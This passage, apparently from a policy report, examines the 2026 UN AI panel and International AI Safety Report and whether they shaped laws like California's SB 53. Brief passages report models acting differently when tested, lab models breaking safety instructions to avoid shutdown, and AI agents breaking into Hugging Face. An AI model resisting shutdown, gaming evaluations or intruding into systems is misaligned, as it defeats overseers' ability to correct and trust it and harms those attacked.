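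During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to be able to guide the panel and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, roughly the reverse of the 1980s, when the United States had insisted on government control of climate assessments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed rules and adopted a vague resolution instead. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write its procedures, whereas a plenary of member states does this for the IPCC.

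The UN took applications in September and October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. The UN's *FAQ* on the panel lists the selection criteria as expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, with "due consideration" for candidates nominated by governments. The Secretary-General then proposed forty candidates, about one in 65 applicants.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed all forty members of the panel, including two Americans, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel had not yet met, so this was an objection to the UN's role in AI rather than to any scientific finding.

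At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They had about three months to write a report for the first Global Dialogue in July. They met once in person, for three days, and more than sixty times online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

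The panel's members describe their text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. No government or UN body approves it, so delegates cannot weaken a sentence about, say, chip exports, but no government has endorsed the findings either. Government endorsement may matter less than it seems, since four governments distanced themselves from the IPCC's 1.5 °C report two months after helping to approve its summary. But the officials who spend a week arguing over an IPCC summary learn what is in it, and AI officials have no equivalent duty.

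| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate science, impacts and responses | Abilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Choice of authors | Elected scientific leaders choose from nominees | An independent team writes, under a chair whom Britain appointed | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
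| Role of governments | Agree the outline and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint members and hear up to two updates a year |
| Time between main reports | Five to seven years | About one year | One year |
| Power to recommend policy | None | None | None |

The last row describes the formal mandates. In practice, the UN panel's members went somewhat beyond theirs by making mild recommendations. They wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are a change that "demands action", and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. They also called a UN-based platform a promising place for governments, scientists and companies to continue talking, and suggested that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General might help. Two of these recommendations would give the UN more to do.

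### Company scientists and company evidence

Governments from the Global North and South agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. However, the Council on Foreign Relations counts four of the panel's forty members who work mainly for big American technology firms. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that outsiders cannot see these declarations. They contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes each expert's form in a searchable database. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not what each gave or on what conditions. The critics stress that they have no evidence of capture. One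 of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is not opposed to the idea of having one.

Excluding company scientists would be a poor solution, because few other people know how developers build and test the most capable systems. Publishing their interests would take little effort and address much of the complaint. The IPCC doesn't publish its authors' declarations of interest either, but a standing committee reviews them.

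A harder problem is where the evidence comes from. The panel warns that developers design most of the safety tests of their own products and choose what to show governments. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel itself relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Their point is well supported by the panel's statement that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75 percent of their new code. The source is a blog post by Google's chief executive about Google, so the panel applied one company's figure to the whole industry. Google also sells AI tools, which gives it a reason to advertise that number.

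The panel couldn't have avoided company evidence entirely. Its account of how well AI finds software flaws draws largely on Anthropic's publications about Mythos, a model the company had not released to the public. Outside researchers can rarely repeat such tests. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides some confirmation. After it began using advanced models to look for security bugs, it fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

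### What the 2026 reports treat as established

Both reports accept that AI systems are improving quickly. The UN panel cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, on which the best score rose from 8 to 45 percent in sixteen months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Bengio and colleagues add that progress is "jagged". A system that answers expert chemistry questions may still miscount the objects in a picture.

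The two groups also agree that some harm is already happening. Criminals use AI for fraud and to make sexual images of people without their consent, and attackers use it to help break into computer systems. Models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a test may not show how they would otherwise behave. In laboratory experiments, some have tried to avoid being shut down by breaking safety instructions.

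Researchers are less certain about the risk of biological weapons, which led several companies to add safeguards in 2025. Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as getting the materials, still stop someone who wants such a weapon. Five months later, the UN panel listed this risk among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. The companies' safeguards are not proof of the danger, since it is reasonable to take precautions against a risk of unknown size.

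The two groups also leave other questions open. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress between now and 2030 could slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. They don't know whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. The UN panel found more than forty kinds of policy instrument for governing AI, but very little evidence on whether any of them work. This last gap may be the most awkward for governments, because it concerns which policies they should adopt.

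The most open disagreement is about economics. The UN panel cites one estimate that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years, and others that it will raise output by 5 to 7 percent in that time. In a scenario where machines do nearly all work, output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply. A survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters found that most of their disagreement remained even when they all assumed the same rate of technical progress. They disagreed mainly about how economies absorb AI, so better measurements of AI would settle only part of the dispute.

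The evidence on jobs is also mixed. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15 percent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. The panel takes this difference as evidence that national institutions shape the outcome. That could be right, but the comparison can't show it, because the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs and the two studies differ in more than the country.

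The two groups differ in tone on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lack the abilities to pose this risk but are improving in relevant ways. The 2025 edition of their report said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. The UN panel wrote in July that the risk "grows significantly" as systems act more independently, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage it. Both statements could be true, but they would give a minister quite different impressions of the urgency.

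The panel's mandate is to record disagreements as well as consensus. Tucker and colleagues complain that it played down disagreements, and in places it did. The members state in the main text that AI-made fakes have "heavily influenced" elections, but acknowledge in a separate box that experts dispute how far AI interfered in the best-known cases. They also list self-improving agents and exponentially accelerating technology as the long-term future of AI, without saying how likely either is. An IPCC author would have had to give a confidence level. Three months was probably too short for forty people to agree on such levels.

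### The evidence dilemma

Both groups use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on AI too early and waiting too long. The UN panel emphasizes the danger of delay more than Bengio and colleagues do, warning that the evidence may come too late to use.

Governments always regulate under some uncertainty, but the problem is worse for AI because the usual ways of reducing uncertainty are failing. Models now get nearly full marks on many standard tests, so those tests are of little use for comparing them. Models may also have seen the answers during training, and they may behave better if they can tell they are being tested. A list of questions reveals little about what a system will do when it works by itself for hours with other software. The companies that know most about these systems also decide what outsiders may inspect.

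Annual publication adds a further delay. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025, so the newest of it was two months old when their report came out and would be more than a year old before a successor could replace it. The UN panel plans to publish briefs on urgent subjects between its yearly reports. These get less scientific scrutiny, so the panel will give up some reliability for speed.

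The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its members suggest harder tests that resemble real work, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. The harder tests are expensive, and the methods for examining models are immature. Monitoring can find harm only after it has begun, which is acceptable for a chatbot that gives bad advice but not for a weapon.

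A government that waits for conclusive evidence accepts one of the dilemma's two risks. This undermines the common argument that governments should wait because waiting is neutral, but it is not by itself an argument for regulation.

### Do these documents speak for the field?

The documents are only partly independent of one another. Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped found the International Dialogues, were also senior advisers to it. The UN panel cites Bengio's report when it describes the evidence dilemma. Groups that share leaders and sources tend to agree, so the second report adds less support than a fully independent one would.

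In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, selected because they had published at leading AI conferences, not for an interest in safety. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. About 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

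These estimates are less reliable than they look. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted responded. When the researchers asked another group specifically about extinction or disempowerment because humans fail to control AI, the median answer was higher, at 10 percent, even though that outcome is a special case of the first one and so can't be more likely. Respondents were evidently guessing, and the more vivid question led them to guess higher. The survey is good evidence that a large minority of AI researchers take catastrophe seriously, but governments can't use it to determine how likely a catastrophe is.

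In a smaller survey from early 2025, by Severin Field, 78 percent of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts also knew the least about such arguments. This suggests that some of the dissent comes from unfamiliarity, though people who aren't worried also have little reason to read about the subject.

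Respondents to the two surveys broadly agreed that the risks deserve research, but they were far from agreeing on how large the risks are. Both surveys predate the models of 2026.

Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear why the UN panel emphasized catastrophic risk and treated the everyday harms of existing systems more thinly. They note that this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members, and say readers can't tell whether it reflects a considered judgment or the panel's membership. The complaint about thin treatment seems unfair, because the report devotes much of its length to children's safety, discrimination, neglected languages and poorer countries' dependence on foreign technology. But they are right that the panel never explains how it ranked its topics.

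### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has said it is nonsense to call AI an existential threat. He led AI research at Meta for years and left in late 2025 to start a company.

LeCun argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and that the systems that eventually do will have a different design. One reason is that language models learn mostly from text, which captures little of the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models have from text. Another reason is that a language model produces its answer one piece at a time, so errors can build up. If each piece has a 1 percent chance of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent and never corrected, an answer of 100 pieces has only a 37 percent chance of staying on course.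 He compares trying to make those future systems safe now to trying to make jet airliners safe before anyone had invented the jet engine.

He also thinks people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals. Engineers would give a machine its goals, build in limits, and improve both through trial and error, as they did with aircraft.

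Many researchers shared at least part of LeCun's technical view. In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. The UN panel also expects a shift towards "world models", which LeCun has advocated for years. These systems learn by interacting with their surroundings and can simulate what might happen next.

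The calculation about errors fits newer models poorly because they check their work and correct mistakes, so their errors are neither independent nor permanent. The length of software task that models can complete has also doubled every four to seven months. Bengio and others add that a machine with no wish to dominate could still resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. The shutdown experiments are consistent with this reply, but researchers set them up to provoke resistance, and LeCun can argue that a better-designed machine would not resist.

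Even if LeCun is right about language models, he has mostly shown that the worst dangers are further away and will come from another kind of system. His argument has little bearing on misuse, since a fraudster or hacker can do harm with a model far below human level. Both men also have a stake in the debate. LeCun's company is building world models, and Bengio runs LawZero, an organisation trying to develop safer AI.

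### Narayanan, Kapoor and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may eventually change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades, because what AI can do in a laboratory matters only once organisations have learned to use it. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, since owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and power companies to adopt AI even more slowly, because their mistakes can do serious harm and they are closely regulated. This would give society time to notice and correct problems.

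They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by itself. A model asked to write a polite business email cannot detect whether the email is part of a fraud. The mail provider's filters and the recipient's bank are better placed to stop it. So they want governments to spend on resilience, defences that work whoever misuses the technology and however capable it becomes. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

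In an earlier essay, they argued against using extinction probabilities in policy. A forecaster can estimate a risk from how often similar events have happened, as insurers do, or derive it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Human extinction from AI has no comparable past events and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check their record on events that have never occurred. The unstable answers in the survey by Grace and colleagues support this argument.

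Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that some harms don't depend on wide adoption. One group with a capable model could attack a water system while most hospitals are still running pilot projects. AI companies also adopt their own tools almost at once, so AI could speed up AI research long before it changes the rest of the economy. Over a billion people already use conversational AI each week. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that asking a chatbot for recipes is different from letting it run a factory, and that defenders get the new tools too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

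The objection to probabilities is sound, but being unable to estimate a risk doesn't show that it is small. A government that ignores the risk is in effect treating it as close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, and recommend measures that would help whether the risk is large or small.

Kapoor was in the writing group for the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers, although outsiders might expect both men to reject it. The report has a section on societal resilience, and the UN panel explains slow adoption with the same history of electric factories. The findings are broad enough to be accepted both by people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe and by people who expect it to resemble electricity. The two groups would still advise a government differently on whether to limit who may build or release the most powerful models.

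## Have AI safety consensus documents changed what governments do?

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its opening findings express concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". A report that scholars wrote for the governor that June uses almost the same words to summarise the International AI Safety Report. Few laws have such a clear textual link to an AI safety consensus document.

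The law's wording shows that its drafters knew the science, at least secondhand. It is harder to say whether California would have passed much the same law anyway.

### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model, keep the ability to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster, but he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he asked three scholars to lead a study.

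The result, in June 2025, was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its descriptions of AI's capabilities and possible harms "build directly upon" the international report. It adopts the international report's three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread use. It also follows that report in separating harms with established evidence, such as scams and privacy violations, from those where the evidence is still growing, such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

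The California report also uses the evidence dilemma as a premise. If governments lack evidence about AI, a sensible first rule is to make companies produce some, for instance by publishing their safety practices, giving outside researchers access and reporting accidents. The international report recommends no policies, so this recommendation was California's own. The two reports also share contributors. Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's lead writers, had helped write the first international edition, and Bengio reviewed the California draft, as did Arvind Narayanan, who is much less worried about catastrophe.

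The drafting history suggests the California report influenced SB 53. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. The final report came out on 17 June, and by 8 July he had added duties to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. The legislature then copied some of the report's principles into the act's findings, in places nearly word for word. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names the governor's working group and its report in those findings, but not the International AI Safety Report.

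Bommasani and colleagues call "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" key instruments for transparency. The act copies this sentence but leaves out third-party evaluations. In July the Assembly's privacy committee added yearly independent audits, starting in 2030, to carry out the report's recommendation. The audits had been dropped by September, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists this first among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The maximum fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the annual revenue above which companies faced the full set of duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.

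The international report reached legislators directly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes it in the second paragraph to answer critics who thought the evidence too thin to justify regulation, and later cites it by page number. The report also gave legislators a respectable way to describe a disagreement they already had. The analysis describes Newsom's veto as a response to the "evidence dilemma", although the passage it quotes from his message doesn't contain the phrase, and the edition of the report it cites came out four months after the veto.

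The act's binding clauses draw less on the report. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. SB 1047 had a similar list in 2024, as did President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order also included the threshold that SB 53 uses to decide which models count, 10^26 computing operations in training. It came out days before governments commissioned the international report at Bletchley.

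Companies were also already doing much of what the act requires. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that this had become industry practice among the major developers. The act makes publication compulsory and forbids materially false statements about the frameworks. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The act therefore imposes real obligations, but a company that already published a framework could continue most of what it was doing. Anthropic supported the bill before it passed, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for further changes.

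SB 53 is binding, so it reaches level 4 on the scale of policy effect. The state report very likely shaped the law and made Newsom willing to sign it. He had refused to sign a law without an expert study, and the Governor of California (2025) presented the act alongside the "science-based analysis" he had requested. The international report contributed less. It supplied the diagnosis and some of the vocabulary, but the scholars in California could probably have produced a similar diagnosis in a few more months.

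SB 53 has a weak mechanism for incorporating future evidence. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation. Under the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Britain's climate law and the Montreal Protocol put more pressure on governments to respond to new findings.

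### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the final California report. The California draft had been public since March and may have influenced the bill, but the main ideas were already circulating. Bommasani and colleagues mention bills in New York and Illinois that would make developers publish safety protocols and undergo yearly audits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as mirroring the New York measure, so each state may have borrowed from the other.

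Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states have also coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. The final New York law is therefore indirectly linked to the international report, through California. But New York had enough reason to match California regardless of the science, because companies dislike following two sets of rules.

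Illinois's SB 315 is a similar bill, but any influence of the scientific report on it is even harder to isolate, because legislators can copy another state's definitions without reading the report behind them. If several states do this, the report influences more laws, but those laws are not independent evidence that it persuades legislators.

### The European code

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025.

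In this case the main link to the international report is the people who worked on it. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's first edition, were among the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter. This is close to what Haas means by an epistemic community, since researchers who had summarised the evidence went on to draft rules for the companies that build the systems, at the European Commission's invitation.

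The report cannot be the source of the duties themselves, though, because European negotiators settled the outlines of the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the interim report appeared. Every signatory of the code agrees to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first three of these dangers were already in the preamble to the AI Act, which describes loss of control as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That wording comes from the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement that governments signed in November 2023, though it is easily mistaken for the influence of a scientific report.

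The experts had the most freedom in deciding how companies should measure and manage these risks. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says signatories will often need to use state-of-the-art methods or better, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. CSET judges that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. If so, the code is stricter than SB 53, which sets no particular standard for companies' safety plans.

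The code is voluntary. In a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, its chairs describe it as one way of complying with the law. Companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code is a level 3 commitment that helps companies meet level 4 duties. The act required a code, so the commission would have needed one even without the international report, and it would probably have hired many of the same experts.

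### Safety institutes and research money

Governments founded the first AI safety institutes too early for the report to have prompted them. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, around the Bletchley summit. The British institute then helped produce the report by providing its secretariat.

The American institute has kept working even as the federal government has moved away from the report. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials evidently found the testing useful for their own purposes, such as national security.

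No government funder appears to have built a programme on the Singapore Consensus, although a list of research priorities is almost a funding plan and should be easier to trace into policy. The largest international effort of the period, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with about £15 million from Britain's institute and partners including its Canadian counterpart. It has its own research agenda, which overlaps with the Singapore list. Some overlap is expected because both draw on the same small community of specialists, so it doesn't show that either shaped the other.

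### Chinese rules

The main evidence from China is testimony from a July meeting of officials and experts, which *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises without identifying speakers, as the meeting's rules required. Participants said that the international reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and guide how people there track risks.

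The claim is plausible. China nominated an expert to the report's advisory panel, and the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, divides risks into risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and wider effects on society. But the framework is guidance, not law, and its categories are broad enough that Chinese officials could have developed them independently. An anonymous remark that mentions no specific statute is weak evidence that the report influenced binding rules. The same participants disagreed over whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI.

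### What the summits took from the reports

The reports are most likely to influence governments at the summits they were written for. Delegates to the Seoul summit in May 2024 received the interim report only days before they met. The summit's most important result was a set of promises by companies to publish safety frameworks. Officials had been negotiating these for weeks, so the report can have had little influence on them.

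The first full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. About sixty countries, including China, then signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement credits the earlier summits with advancing cooperation on safety and notes the companies' promises, but it uses none of the report's specific findings. It mainly covers access, jobs, energy use and market concentration. France had already chosen to hold a summit about action and opportunity, and a report published so late was unlikely to change that.

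The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the statement did too little on national security and lacked practical clarity about global governance, an objection closer to the report's concerns than the statement itself was.

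India, which hosted the next summit in February 2026, made "safe and trusted AI" one of seven themes. It chose the themes in 2025, before the second edition of the report existed. The summit again produced a voluntary declaration, which belongs at level 3. Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on technology and human rights, says the summits and the UN Dialogue have created few lasting mechanisms for collective action. Komaitis (2026), who quotes her in *The Internet Had a North Star*, argues that this is because governments agree that AI needs governing but not on what governing it should achieve.

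Timing can't fully explain why the reports have had little effect on these texts. Diplomats negotiate a summit declaration for months, and host governments could ask for the science earlier. They seem to treat the report as a summit product to present alongside the declaration rather than as material for writing it.

### The first Global Dialogue

The UN tried to connect the two more closely by having its scientific panel present its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries at the two-day meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states.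 By either country count, far more governments attended than had joined the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report.

The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in the same resolution, so the panel's findings did not lead to the Dialogue's creation. The useful test of the panel's influence is what governments did with its findings.

Some speakers used them straight away. One argued, according to a UN transcript, that countries with the most computing power also gain the most say over which risks researchers measure. The speaker cited the panel's estimate that the United States holds about 75 percent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters and China another 15 percent, and cited the panel again for the figure that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main discussions of AI governance. A UN advisory body had published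 that second figure nearly two years earlier, in September 2024. Delegates may find a figure more useful when it comes from the UN's new scientific panel, but citing it is still only level 1.

The Dialogue's two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging:

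- AI could do much for development, but it has wide social and economic effects, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to cooperate.

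The first two points closely match the panel's argument that the AI divide comes from differences in the capacity to influence the technology as well as in access to it. None of the four points mentions loss of control, which the panel had said existing oversight could not adequately manage. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, both the panel's report and the conversations in Geneva acknowledged that AI's abilities were advancing faster than the methods for managing its risks. But that concern did not become one of the headline agreements.

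The consultations before the meeting help explain why. Between January and July the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments had told the UN that capacity was their priority before the panel published anything. The chairs may have taken the point from the panel, but they would have heard it from governments anyway.

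Most of these countries have no company that builds advanced models, so a safety rule there would have little to regulate, whereas a data centre or a training programme would bring visible benefits. The ranking therefore does not show that governments doubt the science on safety. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, the panel's findings on capacity were salient to most of the governments present, while its findings on loss of control were salient to only a few, including the United States and China. Komaitis found those two countries' reluctance to make collective commitments striking.

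The governments' own statements show the same division. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. The article's three legal scholars thought access to the technology was the only recurring theme that could produce real commitments. The European Union also asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline, but governments need little scientific evidence to decide that they want more computing power.

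Child protection was the most promising area where the panel's safety findings matched what governments wanted. The panel had documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health problems, and the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says child protection stood out among the recurring themes of the chairs' summary. But G7 leaders had called for safer digital services for minors three weeks before the Dialogue, so governments were already working on this without the panel. This is another case where nearly everyone shares the goal and evidence can help them choose the means.

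The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The panel's next annual report will inform the meeting, and the panel plans shorter papers before then on the environment, child safety and which policy instruments work. The chairs are supposed to seek common understandings among governments. If they succeed, the process would reach level 3. The General Assembly has so far not authorised a later meeting.

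### The American federal government

The United States stayed off the advisory panel for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report and voted against appointing the members of the UN scientific panel. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The UN panel has no such control, but a government with this view might reasonably fear that international agreement on the risks would lead to international rules.

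American officials still went to Geneva, where Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adopting AI and the economic growth it could bring. The United States also cooperates readily with other countries on growth and supply chains. In June 2026, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth at a summit for Pax Silica, a US initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

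On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that it doesn't directly mention testing, and that it puts security agencies and the Treasury in charge. The order addresses dangers that Bengio and colleagues also describe, such as cyberattacks, but it has no apparent link to their report, and American agencies had their own evidence of those dangers from companies and intelligence work.

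The same administration has tried to limit the laws most clearly connected to the science. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain is a stronger counterexample to the idea that scientific agreement leads to law. It commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and its AI Security Institute employs some of the world's leading specialists. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and after its election win the King's Speech repeated the aim in vaguer terms. By December 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill, and said it would seek international agreement first.

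The British government delayed AI legislation even though it knew the evidence. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay to ministers' wish to stay close to the Trump administration, and the government has also wanted to attract AI investment. Britain could legislate alone, as it did on net zero, but it has few leading developers and would mostly be regulating American companies. The Climate Change Act requires ministers to take advice on emissions targets, but no British law requires them to consider the AI report.

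Britain and the United States allow a rough comparison between governments that studied a report closely and those that kept their distance. Britain did more than any other government to produce the report, but has no law on frontier AI. The American federal government withdrew its support and has a voluntary scheme for early access to models. California was not a member of the international effort, but it used the report and passed a binding law. In this small sample, a government's involvement in the science is a poor guide to whether it will legislate. California had the power to act because most of the leading companies are based there, and a senator who had already tried once was determined to use that power.

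### The cases side by side

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often laws and official documents cite these reports, or an independent evaluation of how governments use them. A simple count would be misleading. It would miss the findings in SB 53, which use ideas from the International AI Safety Report without naming it, and it would include a speech that welcomed the report but ignored its contents.

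| Case | Level reached | Documentary link | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 4 | Strong to the state report; moderate to the International AI Safety Report, through wording in the findings | The legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, and large developers already published frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act | 4 | Weak, mostly through California's law | The bill passed before the final California report, and companies wanted matching rules |
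| Illinois's SB 315 | Not rated | Weak; part of the same family of state bills | Illinois legislators were considering similar ideas in early 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | 3, in support of level 4 duties | Moderate, through experts who worked on both texts | The AI Act required a code, and its list of risks drew on the Bletchley Declaration |
| First AI safety institutes | 2 | None | Governments founded them before the report existed |
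| Research funding and the Singapore Consensus | None shown | None found | Funders and the Consensus draw on the same specialists |
| Chinese rules and frameworks | 3 for the framework; law unconfirmed | Weak; anonymous testimony and similar categories | The categories are broad and easy to reach independently |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations | 3 | Weak | Host governments had already chosen their themes |
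| UN Global Dialogue | 2 | Moderate; the panel opened the meeting and the summary shares its view of capacity | Governments had already ranked capacity first |
| US federal policy | 3 | None apparent | National security, and a preference for voluntary arrangements |
| UK frontier AI bill | No bill; level 2 for AI policy generally | Strong involvement in the report, but no resulting law | Relations with Washington, investment, and a wish for international agreement first |

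## Did the AI incidents of 2026 move governments more than the reports?

The UN panel's warning about loss of control had little effect on what governments agreed in Geneva in early July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of September, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

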